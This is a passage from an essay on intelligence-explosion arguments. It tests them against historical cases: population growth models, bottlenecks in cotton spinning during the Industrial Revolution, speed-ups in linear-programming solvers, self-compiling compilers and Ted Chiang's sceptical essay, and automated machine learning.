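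Erdil and Besiroglu's formal version counts AI workers as capital, alongside buildings and other machines, so that all the inputs to production can be bought. If doubling all this capital multiplies output by 2^b, growth accelerates when r + b is greater than 1, where r is the returns to research, measured for the whole economy. They use an estimate of about 0.32 for r in the United States, so b only has to exceed 0.68. If a second copy of every factory, computer and AI worker would double output, b is 1 and any positive r is enough.

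Reinvestment in hardware makes this condition much easier to meet than the one for software alone, which requires r to be above 1. The history of population therefore supports the argument for a loop through the whole economy better than it supports an explosion inside an AI laboratory with a fixed stock of chips. Each cycle of the wider loop also takes longer, because it requires building chip factories and power stations.

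Erdil and Besiroglu show that AI workers could bring very fast growth even without this acceleration. They put the cost of an AI worker at about $15,000, based on the price of computer hardware and a rough estimate of how much computation a brain does. At that cost, an economy in their model that saves a fifth of its income could grow by more than 30% a year. The calculation assumes that AI software is as efficient as the brain, which nobody had achieved at the time.

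They thought there was about an even chance of widespread automation followed by growth this fast this century, but warned against high confidence in that estimate. Regulation might restrict AI, and land and energy are hard to increase quickly. Any research tasks that still needed people would also be a bottleneck, because the number of people is no longer growing quickly.

The population case suggests another way the AI loop could fail. Population growth slowed because people who could afford more children chose to have fewer, not because humanity ran out of food. An AI loop would likewise depend on companies and governments choosing to spend their gains on more research. Competition gives them strong reasons to do so, but they could spend the money on something else or limit the research because it is dangerous.

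### A smooth curve or separate jumps

Alexander's argument depends on reading history as one continuous acceleration caused by a growing population. In *Long-Term Growth as a Sequence of Exponential Modes*, Hanson (2000) instead divides the history of world output into three modes: hunting, farming and industry. Growth is steady within each mode, at roughly a hundred times the rate of the one before, and the acceleration comes from the transitions between them. Hanson took this as weak evidence that a new mode could arrive within a century, with output doubling in days instead of years.

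The two readings lead to different forecasts. If growth accelerates because the number of researchers rises, slower population growth explains why the acceleration stopped, and growth might accelerate again if AI supplied the missing researchers. If growth comes in jumps, several decades of steady growth are normal and give little indication of when the next jump will come. Hanson's pattern includes only two transitions, to farming and to industry, which is very little evidence for the size or date of a third.

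The ancient data are too poor to settle the matter. Most of Kremer's figures from 10,000 BC to the 19th century come from Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones's *Atlas of World Population History* (1978). McEvedy and Jones joked that they hadn't "pulled the figures out of the sky. Well, not often." Economic historians have complained that many of the estimates are little more than guesses, and that McEvedy and Jones often inferred a region's population from their view of its economy. If they did, a study that finds population rising with technology may partly be finding an assumption used to produce the data.

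Long series for economic output don't provide an independent check. The economist Brad De Long noticed that population growth and output per person were closely related between about 1850 and 1950. He used this relation and Kremer's population figures to estimate output in periods without good records, and Hanson used De Long's series. What We Owe the Future's *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023) adds that Angus Maddison's widely used estimates for years before 1500 also draw heavily on McEvedy and Jones. So several charts that seem to confirm one another may rest on the same atlas.

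Even taken at face value, Kremer's figures don't form a smooth curve. Population grew by about 0.14% a year between 1000 and 500 BC, and it didn't grow that fast again until after AD 1000, when it was more than five times as large. If the growth rate had stayed proportional to population, it would have risen more than fivefold in that time.

Ben Garfinkel's essay *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* started a long debate about this evidence. One participant replied in the comments on the essay that growth could be hyperbolic without being proportional to size. He estimated that since 10,000 BC the growth rate of the world economy had risen with about the 0.55 power of its output. That is a feedback exponent of 1.55, which still leads to infinity. Holden Karnofsky, who has used the people-and-ideas loop in his own writing about AI, calls the data a "reasonable (though ambiguous)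 fit" in Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth*. That seems right to me as a description of the curve, but it leaves open what caused it. -

Yakovenko (2025), in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, repeated the 1960 exercise with data from 10,000 BC to 2023 and found a pattern between a single curve and separate jumps. Population first grew roughly exponentially, multiplying by 2.7 about every 2,800 years. From about 3000 BC it grew somewhat faster than exponentially. Around 1700 its yearly increase quadrupled, which Yakovenko attributes to the Industrial Revolution and fossil fuels, and from then until 2000 it followed a hyperbola that would reach infinity in 2030. He therefore confirms von Foerster's pattern for three centuries rather than two thousand years.

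After 2000 the data no longer follow the hyperbola, and Yakovenko replaces it with a curve that peaks at 8.23 billion in 2030. The new curve fits the data from 1700 to 2023 well, but it already looks doubtful as a forecast. The estimate of 8.3 billion for November 2026 is above his peak, although he fitted World Bank figures, which are slightly lower than the United Nations'. His curve also falls as steeply as it rose, to 5.82 billion in 2062. That would mean losing an average of 75 million people a year, which is more than now die each year, so births would have to almost stop.

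### The equation as a forecast

The 1960 formula predicted the size of the world population well for more than thirty years. IBTimes UK's *Another Doomsday?* (2026) notes that the formula was more accurate in the 1970s and 1980s than many demographers' projections. Actual population was ahead of the formula until the mid-1990s, and in 1987 *Science* published a piece by Stuart Umpleby titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule".

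The formula's failure was visible much earlier in the growth rate than in total population. The formula required growth to rise from 1.6% a year in the 1960s to 1.9% in the 1970s and 2.4% in the 1980s. Actual growth fell from 2.0% to 1.9% and then 1.8%. The growth rate had stopped rising more than a decade before Umpleby's piece appeared, but population was so far above the formula's prediction that the prediction didn't overtake it until the 1990s. One weak decade wouldn't have been conclusive, since growth had also dipped in the middle of the 19th century and then recovered, but two in a row, with birth rates falling, were much stronger evidence that the formula no longer held.

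The good fit also made the date look more certain than it was. The margin of five and a half years assumed that the formula was right. Yakovenko reports that other researchers fitted the data up to 2000 reasonably well with final dates of 2030, 2040 and 2050. *End of the world in 2026?* adjusts the power in the formula and gets a reasonable fit even with a date around 2100.

More precise population figures wouldn't have revealed that the link between extra output and extra people was about to fail. The formula contains only the number of people, not income or births. For most of the two thousand years it covers, extra output did lead to extra people, so the totals couldn't show what would happen once most people were well off. The evidence was in the richer countries, where birth rates had been falling for decades as incomes rose. This decline wasn't visible in world totals because death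 rates were falling quickly in poorer countries. Death rates can fall only so far, but while they were falling, population rose above the formula's predictions and the loop looked stronger than ever.

A chart of AI capability could hide a weak link in the same way. To find one, forecasters would have to measure the links separately: what share of their revenue AI companies spend on further research, how many AI researchers that money buys, and how much progress each additional researcher makes.

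## Cotton spinning in the Industrial Revolution

Cotton is the standard historical example of a moving bottleneck, in which a machine speeds up the slowest step of a process and another step becomes the limit. Workers picked the seeds out of raw cotton, combed the fibres straight ("carding"), drew them into loose ropes ("rovings"), spun the rovings into yarn and wove the yarn into cloth. Separate groups of workers did most of these steps, so historians can examine each one, which they can't do with world population totals. Between the 1730s and the 1830s, inventors in Britain and the United States mechanised nearly all of the steps. Spinners came to produce about a hundred times as much yarn per day, but growth in the British economy as a whole picked up only gradually.

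### From the flying shuttle to the power loom

In 1733 John Kay invented the flying shuttle, which let a weaver send the crosswise thread through the loom by jerking a cord instead of passing it from hand to hand. Yarn was already scarce. Lumen Learning's *The British Textile Industry* estimates that one handloom weaver needed the output of four to eight spinners. Faster weaving made the shortage worse. Edward Baines, an early historian of the industry, wrote in 1835 that spinning wheels turned from morning till night in thousands of cottages and still could not keep up with the weavers (reprinted in *Edward Baines on the Mechanization of Spinning*).

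Three machines ended the shortage. World History Encyclopedia's *The Textile Industry in the British Industrial Revolution* dates James Hargreaves's spinning jenny to 1764, Richard Arkwright's water frame to 1769 and Samuel Crompton's mule to 1779, though other accounts differ by a year or two. The jenny let one person spin many threads at once by turning a wheel by hand. The water frame spun continuously and made the strong yarn that weavers needed for the lengthwise threads of cloth. The mule could make yarn for both lengthwise and crosswise threads, and could spin much finer yarn than the other machines.

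There was now plenty of yarn and too few weavers, but weaving remained largely a hand trade for about half a century after the jenny. Edmund Cartwright patented a power loom in 1785, but it worked poorly, and the factory he opened in Doncaster closed after a few years. Handloom weavers burned down a Manchester factory that had installed 24 of his looms. Britain still had only about 2,400 power looms in 1813. Richard Roberts patented a reliable cast-iron loom in 1822, and England had about 80,000 power looms by the early 1830s.

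The spinning machines also needed far more raw cotton. British manufacturers used about 3 million pounds a year in the 1770s and 280 million in the 1830s. In the United States, removing the seeds was the slow step until Eli Whitney built his cotton gin in 1793–94. According to *Fall River and Its Industries*, one worker with a gin could clean a thousand pounds in the time it took to clean five or six by hand, and the American crop grew from 8 million pounds in 1795 to 40 million in 1801. The comparison with bare hands somewhat overstates the gin's advance, since growers in India had used hand-turned roller gins for over a thousand years. The gin did not speed up planting or picking, which American planters expanded by forcing more enslaved people to work more land.

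These steps overlapped, though accounts of the moving bottleneck often present them as a sequence. The gin came nearly thirty years before Roberts's loom, so in the early 1790s the industry was short of both weavers and cleaned cotton. The shortages also lasted for different lengths of time. The American crop increased fivefold within six years after the gin became available, whereas Cartwright's loom needed almost four decades of improvement.

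### How much faster spinning became

The best-known figures for spinning productivity are Harold Catling's, which Stanley Chapman and many later writers have used. Catling estimated that a hand spinner needed 50,000 hours to spin 100 pounds of cotton. Crompton's first mule reduced this to roughly 2,000 hours in 1779. Lifeclub's *Empire of Cotton Summary and Review*, a summary of a history of the cotton trade, gives 135 hours for 1825. These figures imply that spinners became about 370 times as productive in half a century.

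Maw, Solar and colleagues (2022) show in *After the great inventions* why this is too high for ordinary yarn. The "count" of a yarn is the number of 840-yard hanks in a pound, so a higher count means a finer thread. Catling's figures are for an 80-count yarn. Nobody in Britain made yarn that fine before the mule, so he took his starting point from Indian hand spinners. British spinners mostly made yarn of about 16 count, which is much quicker to spin.

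Maw and colleagues instead estimate how many hanks one worker, including assistants, could produce in a day. The table assumes a twelve-hour day and converts their estimates into the hours needed to spin 1,600 hanks, the length of thread in 100 pounds of 16-count yarn.

| Method | Period | Hanks per worker per day | Hours for 1,600 hanks | Gain over the wheel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spinning wheel | 1760s | 8 | 2,400 | 1 |
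| Jenny | 1770s | 26 | 750 | 3.2 |
| Water frame | 1770s | 51 | 375 | 6.4 |
| Hand-driven mule | 1770s | 40 | 480 | 5 |
| Jenny | 1790s | 74 | 258 | 9.3 |
| Water frame | 1790s | 92 | 209 | 11.5 |
| Hand-driven mule | 1790s | 141 | 136 | 17.6 |
| Power-assisted mule | early 1830s | 828 | 23 | 103.5 |

The table understates the gains from the water frame and the mule, which made finer yarn than the wheel. Even so, the revised figures attribute a larger share of the progress to improvements made after the mule was invented. In Catling's series, the invention of the mule multiplied productivity by 25, and later improvements multiplied it by about another 15. In the revised series, the first mule multiplied productivity by only 5, and half a century of improvement multiplied it by about another 20.

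Output on the first machines did not rise in proportion to the number of spindles, because each spindle worked slowly and threads often broke. A jenny with 16 spindles produced only about three times as much as a wheel with one. A forecaster who counted spindles would have overestimated the jenny's effect by a factor of about five, and counting copies of an AI system could lead to the same mistake. Arkwright made a similar mistake in 1772, when he expected each worker in his new factory to soon produce a thousand hanks a day. The industry did not reach that rate until well into the nineteenth century.

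Cotton preparation also limited the gains from the jenny. One woman could card and rove enough for three hand spinners, so four workers kept three wheels running. A jenny did the work of three wheels but needed up to one preparer of its own, so two workers now produced as much as four had before. Spinning had become three times as productive, but yarn output per worker only doubled, from about 94 to 187 pounds a year. Amdahl's law predicts this result, because preparation had not sped up. Power-driven carding machines then sped up preparation as well, and yarn output per worker reached 894 pounds in 1817 and about 2,900 in 1850.

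Lower labour costs made yarn cheaper. In estimates by the economic historian Knick Harley, cited by Maw and colleagues, the inflation-adjusted cost that spinning added to a piece of cloth fell sharply between the late 1780s and the early nineteenth century and fell again in the 1820s. By 1812 the labour in a pound of 40-count yarn cost one shilling in Britain and more than three in India, although Indian wages were far lower.

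### Why the whole economy grew so slowly

Crafts (1985), in *British Economic Growth during the Industrial Revolution*, argued that British growth between 1780 and the 1820s was considerably slower than historians had believed. They had long thought that growth took off in the late eighteenth century. Crafts and Harley (1992) restated the case in *Output growth and the British industrial revolution*. Crafts later added new evidence on employment and found that industrial productivity had grown faster than scholars thought in the 1980s, though still more slowly than the older accounts claimed. His last survey, *Understanding productivity growth in the industrial revolution* (2021), again found a gradual acceleration and no take-off.

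Cotton's small share of the economy explains much of the gap. *What can the early Industrial Revolution teach us about technology and work* (2026), a research summary by the MIT Shaping the Future of Work Initiative, puts that share at 1% of national output in the early 1780s and at least 7% in 1813. If the rest of the economy had not grown, a rise from 1% to 7% would have made total output only about 6.5% larger after thirty years, or 0.2% growth a year.

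That calculation values cotton goods at each year's prices, which were falling. Measuring the quantity of goods gives cotton a larger role, but the result then depends heavily on cotton's weight in the total. Between 1770 and 1815 cotton output grew about 23-fold, while output in most other industries rose by between 40% and 200%. If all the other industries doubled their output, an illustrative starting weight of 10% for cotton would make total industrial output grow 4.1-fold, while a weight of 3% would make it grow only 2.6-fold. Much of the dispute over growth in this period is about such weights, because cotton and iron grew so much faster than everything else.

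Cotton mattered more to the British economy as the industry grew, and Macmillan's *Technological Innovations and Early Factories* puts it at 22% of British industrial production by 1831. But by then, yarn output per worker was no longer rising as quickly as in the first decades after the machines were introduced.

The same arithmetic applies to AI. Very fast progress in one part of research or the economy can occur alongside slow growth in the whole, so either one is only weak evidence against the other.

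### The handloom weavers

Workers at a bottleneck can benefit from automation elsewhere as long as their own task needs people. Cheap yarn raised demand for weavers, and in 1806 handloom weavers earned about twice as much as workers in cotton factories. By 1820 they earned 25% less. Their real wages fell to about a quarter of their peak and then kept falling.

*Learning from Ricardo and Thompson* (Acemoglu and Johnson, 2024) uses the handloom weavers to argue that workers don't automatically share in the gains from new machines. David Ricardo, the leading economist of the time, had expected machinery to help workers but changed his mind, probably because of what happened in textiles. The weavers had few good alternatives. Machines had already taken over spinning, the factories were growing too slowly to employ many of them, and no other industry in Lancashire was booming. Many also disliked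 the discipline and dangerous conditions of factory work. Handloom weavers still outnumbered factory workers two to one in 1820, and their number did not fall until the 1830s.

The power loom probably doesn't explain the whole collapse in handloom weavers' wages. In 1813 there were 2,400 power looms and hundreds of thousands of handloom weavers, so the machines could not have done much of the weaving when wages first fell. High wages had attracted many people to a trade that was fairly easy to learn, and war had disrupted exports. The power loom then prevented wages from recovering.

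The weavers' experience also doesn't represent that of all British workers. Crafts, in *Slow Real Wage Growth during the Industrial Revolution*, finds that labour's share of national income changed little over the period, and attributes slow wage growth largely to modest productivity growth across the economy. The weavers are better evidence about people whose one skill becomes the next target of automation. If AI takes over most research tasks, pay for the remaining ones may rise for a while, but this wouldn't show that those tasks are hard to automate, and it would give companies a stronger reason to automate them.

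### Did cotton feed back into invention?

The cotton industry's output fed back into its technology only through money and demand, because more yarn did not help anyone design a better spinning machine. Profits paid for new mills, and shortages gave inventors a reason to work on the next step.

The machine makers came closer to a feedback loop. Specialist firms appeared in the 1790s, most of them small and short-lived. They replaced wooden parts with iron and improved the gearing, which let mules run faster and carry more spindles. Roberts, who patented the cast-iron loom and a self-acting mule, also built increasingly precise machine tools in Manchester. These tools could make accurate parts for textile machines and for better machine tools, and other industries could use them too. This was what *Iron Makes Iron* calls weak recursion, because people still designed each new tool.

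The loop was also slow. Improvements could spread through the mills only about as fast as machines were replaced. A Scottish mill owner said in 1816 that spinning machines needed replacing every four or five years, while historians' estimates of depreciation imply lives of about seven to thirteen years. Improvements took longer to reach other industries. *The Industrial Revolution*, an older economic history, notes that most wool spinners kept the hand wheel long after the jenny had succeeded in cotton. Kishtainy (2025), in *A New Industrial Revolution?*, reports Crafts's finding that steam power brought substantial productivity gains only after 1830, because the industries that used it had been such a small part of the economy.

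The record shows no sign of a growth explosion in spinning itself. Output per worker on the mule doubled about every ten years between 1779 and the 1790s, and about every fifteen years from then until the early 1830s. The dates are too rough to put much weight on the difference, but the growth rate clearly wasn't rising. Some kinds of improvement had diminishing returns. The average mule went from about 100 to 200 spindles in the decade after the late 1780s, but did not pass 300 until the late 1820s. By then, mill owners were getting more from faster spindles and from having one spinner run two mules. Nobody knows how much inventive effort went into these improvements, so the figures can't be used to estimate β or the returns to research.

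Cotton is therefore good evidence that a huge speed-up in one task can have a much smaller effect on the whole process, and that the next bottleneck may last anywhere from a few years to half a century. It is weaker evidence about how long bottlenecks in AI research would last. A spinning jenny could not weave or clean cotton, so each new shortage lasted until someone invented a different machine. An AI system that could switch from writing code to designing experiments might clear some bottlenecks much sooner, though it would still have to wait for new chip factories.

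## Linear programming and compilers: optimisation handed to machines

In the twentieth century computers took over two kinds of optimisation that people had done by hand. Linear programming finds the cheapest or most profitable way to meet a set of requirements. Compiling translates a program into processor instructions, ideally ones that run fast. Both fields made large gains without a growth explosion. A linear programming solver produces a plan, such as a delivery schedule, which doesn't help anyone write a better solver. But a compiler can compile itself, so some sceptics about an intelligence explosion treat compilers as a precedent.

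### A diet with two foods

Suppose a person needs 2,000 calories and 80 grams of protein a day and can buy only bread and beans. A serving of bread costs 10 cents and provides 200 calories and 5 grams of protein. A serving of beans costs 20 cents and provides 200 calories and 15 grams of protein.

Let x be the servings of bread and y the servings of beans. The calorie requirement simplifies to x + y ≥ 10 and the protein requirement to x + 3y ≥ 16. The cost to minimise is 10x + 20y cents. A linear program is any problem like this, where the cost and the requirements involve only sums of quantities multiplied by constants.

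On a graph, the adequate diets fill a region with straight edges and three corners. Cost rises or falls steadily along a straight edge, so one of the corners must be the cheapest diet.

| Corner | Bread | Beans | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bread only | 16 | 0 | $1.60 |
| Beans only | 0 | 10 | $2.00 |
| Both | 7 | 3 | $1.30 |

The simplex method, which the mathematician George Dantzig invented in 1947, moves from corner to corner as long as the cost falls. Here it starts with bread alone. Swapping three servings of bread for one of beans leaves the protein unchanged and saves 10 cents. After three swaps, the diet contains exactly 2,000 calories. From then on, replacing a serving of bread takes a whole serving of beans and adds 10 cents, so the method stops at $1.30.

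A short calculation proves that this is the optimum. Multiplying both requirements by 5 and adding them gives 10x + 20y ≥ 130. The left side is the cost, so no adequate diet can cost less than $1.30.

### The 1947 trial

During the Second World War, the economist George Stigler looked for the cheapest diet that would supply enough of nine nutrients from a list of 77 foods. About 460 billion combinations might be corners of the set of adequate diets, and he had no exact method for finding the cheapest. He used a rule of thumb and found a diet that cost $39.93 a year at 1939 prices.

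Dantzig (1990), in *The Diet Problem*, recalls how Jack Laderman of the National Bureau of Standards tested the simplex method on Stigler's data in the autumn of 1947. Laderman divided the 77 columns of figures among nine clerks with hand-operated desk calculators. They needed about 120 person-days to find the optimum, which was $39.69. (Bixby (2012), in *A Brief History of Linear and Mixed-Integer Programming Computation*, gives the problem 21 constraints, but Dantzig's account and Bixby's own later lecture slides give nine.)

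The clerks' diet cost $39.69, which was 24 cents, or 0.6%, less than Stigler's. That was the true minimum for those data, so faster solvers could only reach the same answer sooner or take on larger problems. By 1953 a team at the RAND Corporation could solve a version of the diet problem in about eight hours, and spent much of that time feeding cards into the machine by hand.

### How much faster the solvers became

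Robert Bixby, who has led the solver company Gurobi, measured the progress of CPLEX, a leading commercial solver, from 1988 to 2004. Better algorithms made it about 3,300 times as fast at linear programming, and better computers contributed another factor of 1,600. Together they made it 5.28 million times as fast, enough to cut two months of computing to roughly one second.

Specialists had not expected this, because in the 1980s they generally believed that the simplex method had little room left for improvement after nearly forty years of development. Then in 1984 Narendra Karmarkar published a rival method that revived interest in the whole field. The burst also ended, and Bixby wrote in 2012 that the standard algorithms had hardly improved since 2004.

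Many decisions require whole numbers, such as how many factories to build. Mixed-integer programming handles these problems by solving a series of linear programs. If the first solution uses 2.5 trucks, the solver splits the problem into two branches, one with at most two trucks and the other with at least three. It repeats this for other fractions, and drops any branch that can't improve on the best whole-number solution so far.

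Bixby ran twelve versions of CPLEX, released from 1991 to 2007, on 1,892 real-world problems of this kind. He multiplied the gains from each version to the next, which gave a factor of more than 29,000 from software alone. The largest single gain, more than tenfold, came in 1998. That year the developers set out to add as much as possible of thirty years of published theory that commercial solvers had ignored, and a backlog of that size can produce a burst of progress only once.

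The figure of 29,000 needs care. *Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020* (Koch, Berthold and colleagues, 2022) reports that Andrea Lodi compared the 1991 and 2007 versions directly and found an average speed-up of only 68. Both tests stopped each run after 30,000 seconds. In a direct comparison, a problem that would have taken the old version a century therefore counts as 30,000 seconds, which hides most of the gain. Bixby's chain of comparisons avoids some of this, but each link covers a different set of problems, so the product isn't the speed-up on any one set. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) adds that the head of a solver company had an incentive to show a lot of progress.

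Koch and colleagues compared the best solvers of about 2001 with those of 2020. The table gives their results beside the earlier ones, with the doubling time that each algorithmic gain implies.

| Comparison | Period | Gain from algorithms | Gain from computers | Doubling time, algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bixby, linear | 1988–2004 | 3,300 | 1,600 | 1.4 years |
| Bixby, mixed-integer, chained | 1991–2007 | 29,000 | – | 1.1 years |
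| Lodi, mixed-integer, direct | 1991–2007 | 68 | – | 2.6 years |
| Koch and colleagues, linear | 2001–2020 | 9 | 20 | 6 years |
| Koch and colleagues, mixed-integer | 2001–2020 | 50 | 20 | 3.5 years |

The doubling times are only roughly comparable because the test problems differ, but they show no sign of a rising growth rate. The averages also leave out the most useful progress. Of 240 mixed-integer test problems, 149 could not be solved by any old solver, even with a day on a modern computer. The new solvers took an average of 104 seconds on them. Koch and colleagues found that when an unsolvable problem becomes solvable, better algorithms are nearly always the reason, while faster computers mostly help with problems that are already easy.

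Better algorithms have also mattered about as much as hardware in the neighbouring field of SAT solvers, programs that look for a way to make a set of logical conditions all true. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) describes a test in which Fichte, Hecher and Szeider ran 2019 solvers on 1999 computers, and solvers from the early 2000s on 2019 computers. Both combinations solved a similar number of problems.

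### Why there was no runaway growth

Solvers changed how large organisations plan. In the 1960s Phillips Petroleum used them to relocate factories in Europe, British Petroleum used them to choose refinery investments, and Britain's National Coal Board used them to select mines for closure. *The Mathematics of László Lovász* (2023) lists vehicle and passenger routing among the problems that later became solvable at practical sizes.

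But people, not delivery schedules, supplied the ideas for better algorithms, and the solvers' output helped them only through revenue and demand, much as in cotton spinning. Within the field, one improvement did help another. Faster linear programming sped up mixed-integer solvers, which solve many linear programs, and the computers of the 1970s let researchers try ideas that had been unworkable before. The bottleneck also moved. By 2012 the underlying linear programs were holding up about 2% of real mixed-integer problems, and Bixby warned that they could become a significant bottleneck again.

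Planning also requires someone to gather the data and state the problem, so Amdahl's law limits how much time a faster solver can save.

Dantzig learned how hard it can be to state a problem correctly when he used RAND's computer to plan his own diet in the early 1950s. He gave it data on more than 500 foods, capped his calories at 1,500 a day and told it to maximise fullness, which he defined as the weight of the food minus its water. The optimal diet included 500 gallons of vinegar, because his data listed vinegar as containing no water. He removed vinegar, and the next solution included 200 bouillon cubes a day. He limited the cubes to three and got two pounds of bran, then limited the bran and got two pounds of molasses. His wife Anne finally wrote a diet herself using the good ideas from the computer's menus, and he lost 22 pounds on it. The computer had solved every version of the problem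 correctly, so a machine a million times faster would have produced the same diets, only sooner.

Larger problems also use up gains in speed quickly. Every extra yes-or-no decision doubles the number of possible plans, so a solver that checked them all could handle only about twenty more decisions after becoming a million times faster. Real solvers avoid most of this checking. According to *Operational Research* (2023), researchers in the late 1990s routinely solved real problems with thousands of variables, though one artificial family of problems remained especially hard. Koch and colleagues also observe that each new algorithmic idea helps a smaller share of problems than the last. This suggests diminishing returns, but the studies don't record how much research effort went into the solvers, so nobody can calculate r from them.

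### What compilers automated

A processor can carry out only simple instructions, such as fetching a number from memory or adding two numbers. Early programmers wrote these instructions themselves. In 1957 IBM released FORTRAN, a programming language and compiler that John Backus's team had developed for the IBM 704. Programmers could write a formula much as it appears in a textbook, and the compiler chose the instructions, assigned memory locations and selected which values to keep in the processor's few fast registers. Backus's team worked hard on optimisation because they expected programmers to reject a compiler whose programs ran much slower than handwritten ones.

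An optimising compiler makes a program faster without changing its results. If a program multiplies the same two numbers a million times inside a loop, the compiler can move the multiplication outside the loop and do it once. But it generally keeps the programmer's method, so if the programmer chose a slow sorting algorithm, the compiler tunes that algorithm rather than replacing it with a faster one.

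This may be why compilers have improved programs so much more slowly than new algorithms have improved solvers. In the late 1990s Todd Proebsting, a compiler researcher at Microsoft, proposed that advances in compiler optimisation double the speed of programs every 18 years, a claim now known as Proebsting's law. He assumed that switching on all of a compiler's optimisations makes a typical program about four times as fast, and that researchers had taken about 36 years to achieve this. Two doublings in 36 years come to about 4% a year, while hardware was then improving by roughly 60% a year.

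Both inputs are rough assumptions, and the law leaves out the programmers' time that compilers save, which is probably their greater benefit. Koch and colleagues' hardware tests offer limited support for the law, since the compiler seemed to have little effect on solver speed. Where speed mattered most, people also kept writing instructions by hand long after 1957. Bixby reports that programmers wrote the leading solvers of the 1970s and early 1980s almost entirely in assembler, a notation for individual machine instructions.

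### Compiling the compiler

Ted Chiang, a science fiction author and technical writer, described the self-compiling compiler in an essay for The New Yorker, *Why Computers Won’t Make Themselves Smarter* (2021). A programmer has a poor compiler, CompilerZero, and writes the source code for a better one. She compiles that code with CompilerZero to get CompilerOne. CompilerOne produces fast programs but runs slowly itself, because CompilerZero generated its machine code. So she uses CompilerOne to recompile its own source code. The result, CompilerTwo, produces fast programs and runs fast itself.

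The improvement ends there. Suppose CompilerOne takes 60 seconds to translate its source code and CompilerTwo takes 30. Both follow the same rules, so they produce the same instructions from the same source code. CompilerTwo therefore produces a copy of itself, which also takes 30 seconds. Developers of the widely used GCC compiler use this as a test. They compile GCC repeatedly with itself, and if the second and third versions differ, something has gone wrong.

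Yudkowsky wrote the general point as an equation in the comments on *Sustained Strong Recursion*, a post from his debate with Hanson. Recursion, in his sense, turns a process where y = F(t) into one where dy/dt = F(y). If F is flat or bounded, the loop can stall "for a billion years". Making a compiler faster doesn't improve its rules, so it adds nothing to the next round.

Real compilers have a weak link of this kind. *Compilers Should Have a Superoptimize Flag* (2025) points out that they skip slow optimisations because programmers won't wait more than a few seconds. A faster compiler could fit more optimisation into the same wait. If each doubling of optimisation work makes programs 5% faster, a compiler that became twice as fast could make its next version 5% faster. But 5% is only about 7% of a doubling, so the version after that gains about 0.3%, and the total never passes 5.4%. In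 chain-reaction terms, k is about 0.07, far below the threshold.

### Chiang's argument, premise by premise

Chiang argues that nobody has given a good reason to expect an intelligence explosion, though he doesn't claim that one is impossible. He starts with Good's definition of an ultraintelligent machine, which he compares to St Anselm's proof that God exists because God is by definition the greatest being imaginable. He fairly criticises Good on the grounds that defining a machine that surpasses people at everything, including machine design, doesn't show that anyone can build it.

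Chiang's next premise is that intelligence may not be able to produce greater intelligence. Many people have an IQ of 130 and some have 160, but none of them can raise another person's IQ from 70 to 100, which ought to be easier than raising it from 300 to 350. Perhaps a person with an IQ of 300 could only raise others to 200. *Why Computers Probably Will Make Themselves Smarter*, a reply on a personal blog, objects that 50 one-point steps could achieve the same as one large step. That is true if the steps don't get harder, which is what Chiang doubts. The reply's stronger point is that AI developers can enlarge a system they don't fully understand by giving it more computing power, whereas nobody can attach a second brain to a person.

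Chiang also doubts that speed can replace insight. An AI equal to an average programmer, running a hundred times as fast, could write nearly as much code in a year as Windows XP contains, but that wouldn't give it the breakthrough needed for a more intelligent AI. This is a good reason not to count raw speed as research progress, but his example is an average programmer, whereas the AI in the explosion argument would be able to do research.

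His precedent is the compiler, a program that produces programs, often with speed as a goal. All progress in compilers since the 1960s has come from human programmers. Earlier AI research had a similar record. Hall (2007), in *Self-improving AI*, noted that attempts to build a system that could improve itself indefinitely had failed consistently for half a century, and that critics called the idea the "bootstrap fallacy".

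Chiang also considers specialised compilers. Compilers for Halide, a language only for image processing, can match or beat human programmers because they deal with such a narrow range of programs. But nobody can write a compiler in Halide, so a Halide compiler can't compile itself. General-purpose compilers can compile themselves, but they have trouble matching human programmers. He infers that optimising for generality is hard, and that an explosion would require almost unlimited success at it. The trade-off is real in compilers, but an explosion doesn't require that much success, because growth can go very far before it reaches a ceiling. His evidence about AI is also out of date. He described programs that played chess or a handful of similar games, whereas a single language model can now write code, essays and proofs.

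Chiang's last premise is that innovation comes from societies, and that individuals rarely innovate repeatedly. Isaac Newton invented calculus, but other people built most of what followed from it. Chiang suggests that an AI explosion might need a digital population close to the size of humanity, since only one person in several thousand can earn a doctorate in physics. This ratio wouldn't apply to software, because a company that had trained one AI capable of physics research could copy it without training thousands of others. However, the copies might all think alike, which would weaken the exchange of ideas that Chiang considers essential.

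### Can a machine invent the next optimisation?

Yudkowsky had used the compiler example himself in November 2008, in the debate he and Hanson later published. He agreed that a compiler run on its own source code gains speed once and then produces the same output again. He thought this was because a compiler applies optimisations but can't invent new ones. An AI that understood how compilers work, he argued, could rewrite the source code, and each rewrite would give it a better starting point for the next.

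On this account, the compiler stops improving after CompilerTwo because nobody thinks of a better rule and writes it down, a step the loop leaves to people. This refutes the idea that any program that can process itself will keep improving, but it is hardly evidence about an AI that can do the missing step.

Tim Tyler, a programmer who took part in the debate, rejected the sharp line between applying and inventing. In the comments on *What I Think If Not Why*, he accused Yudkowsky of treating insight as something a machine either has or lacks. Programs that reorganise code or detect errors had been working on their own code for decades. In *The Intelligence Explosion Is Happening Now*, Tyler argues that machines are taking over programming task by task, and that people will leave the process gradually as they review the machines' work less often. He therefore expects no sudden speed-up when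 the last person leaves.

His description of the past is convincing, though people wrote nearly all of those tools. The forecast is less convincing because, under Amdahl's law, speed can rise sharply at the end even if the share of tasks automated grows gradually.

Compiler research supports the view that invention comes in degrees. In 1987 Henry Massalin described a "superoptimizer", which tried every short sequence of instructions until it found the shortest one that did a given job. It found new optimisations without understanding programming, and some of them surprised experienced programmers. But the search became impractical for long sequences. With 100 possible instructions at each position, a computer a million times as fast could search sequences only three instructions longer.

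### Automated machine learning

The closest modern analogue of the self-compiling compiler is automated machine learning, or AutoML, which uses computer search to design parts of machine learning systems. It automated choices that researchers used to make by trial and error, such as how large to make each training step and how to arrange the layers of a neural network.

In 2016 Barret Zoph and Quoc Le at Google trained one neural network to propose designs for others. Their system trained each proposed network, measured how well it recognised small images and used the score to improve later proposals. After testing 12,800 designs on 800 graphics processors, it had found one about as accurate as the best human designs.

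Later tests raised doubts about how much the search contributed to such results. In 2019 Liam Li and Ameet Talwalkar found that random search could compete with leading methods on standard benchmarks. If randomly chosen designs do nearly as well, most of their quality comes from the people who decided which designs the search could consider.

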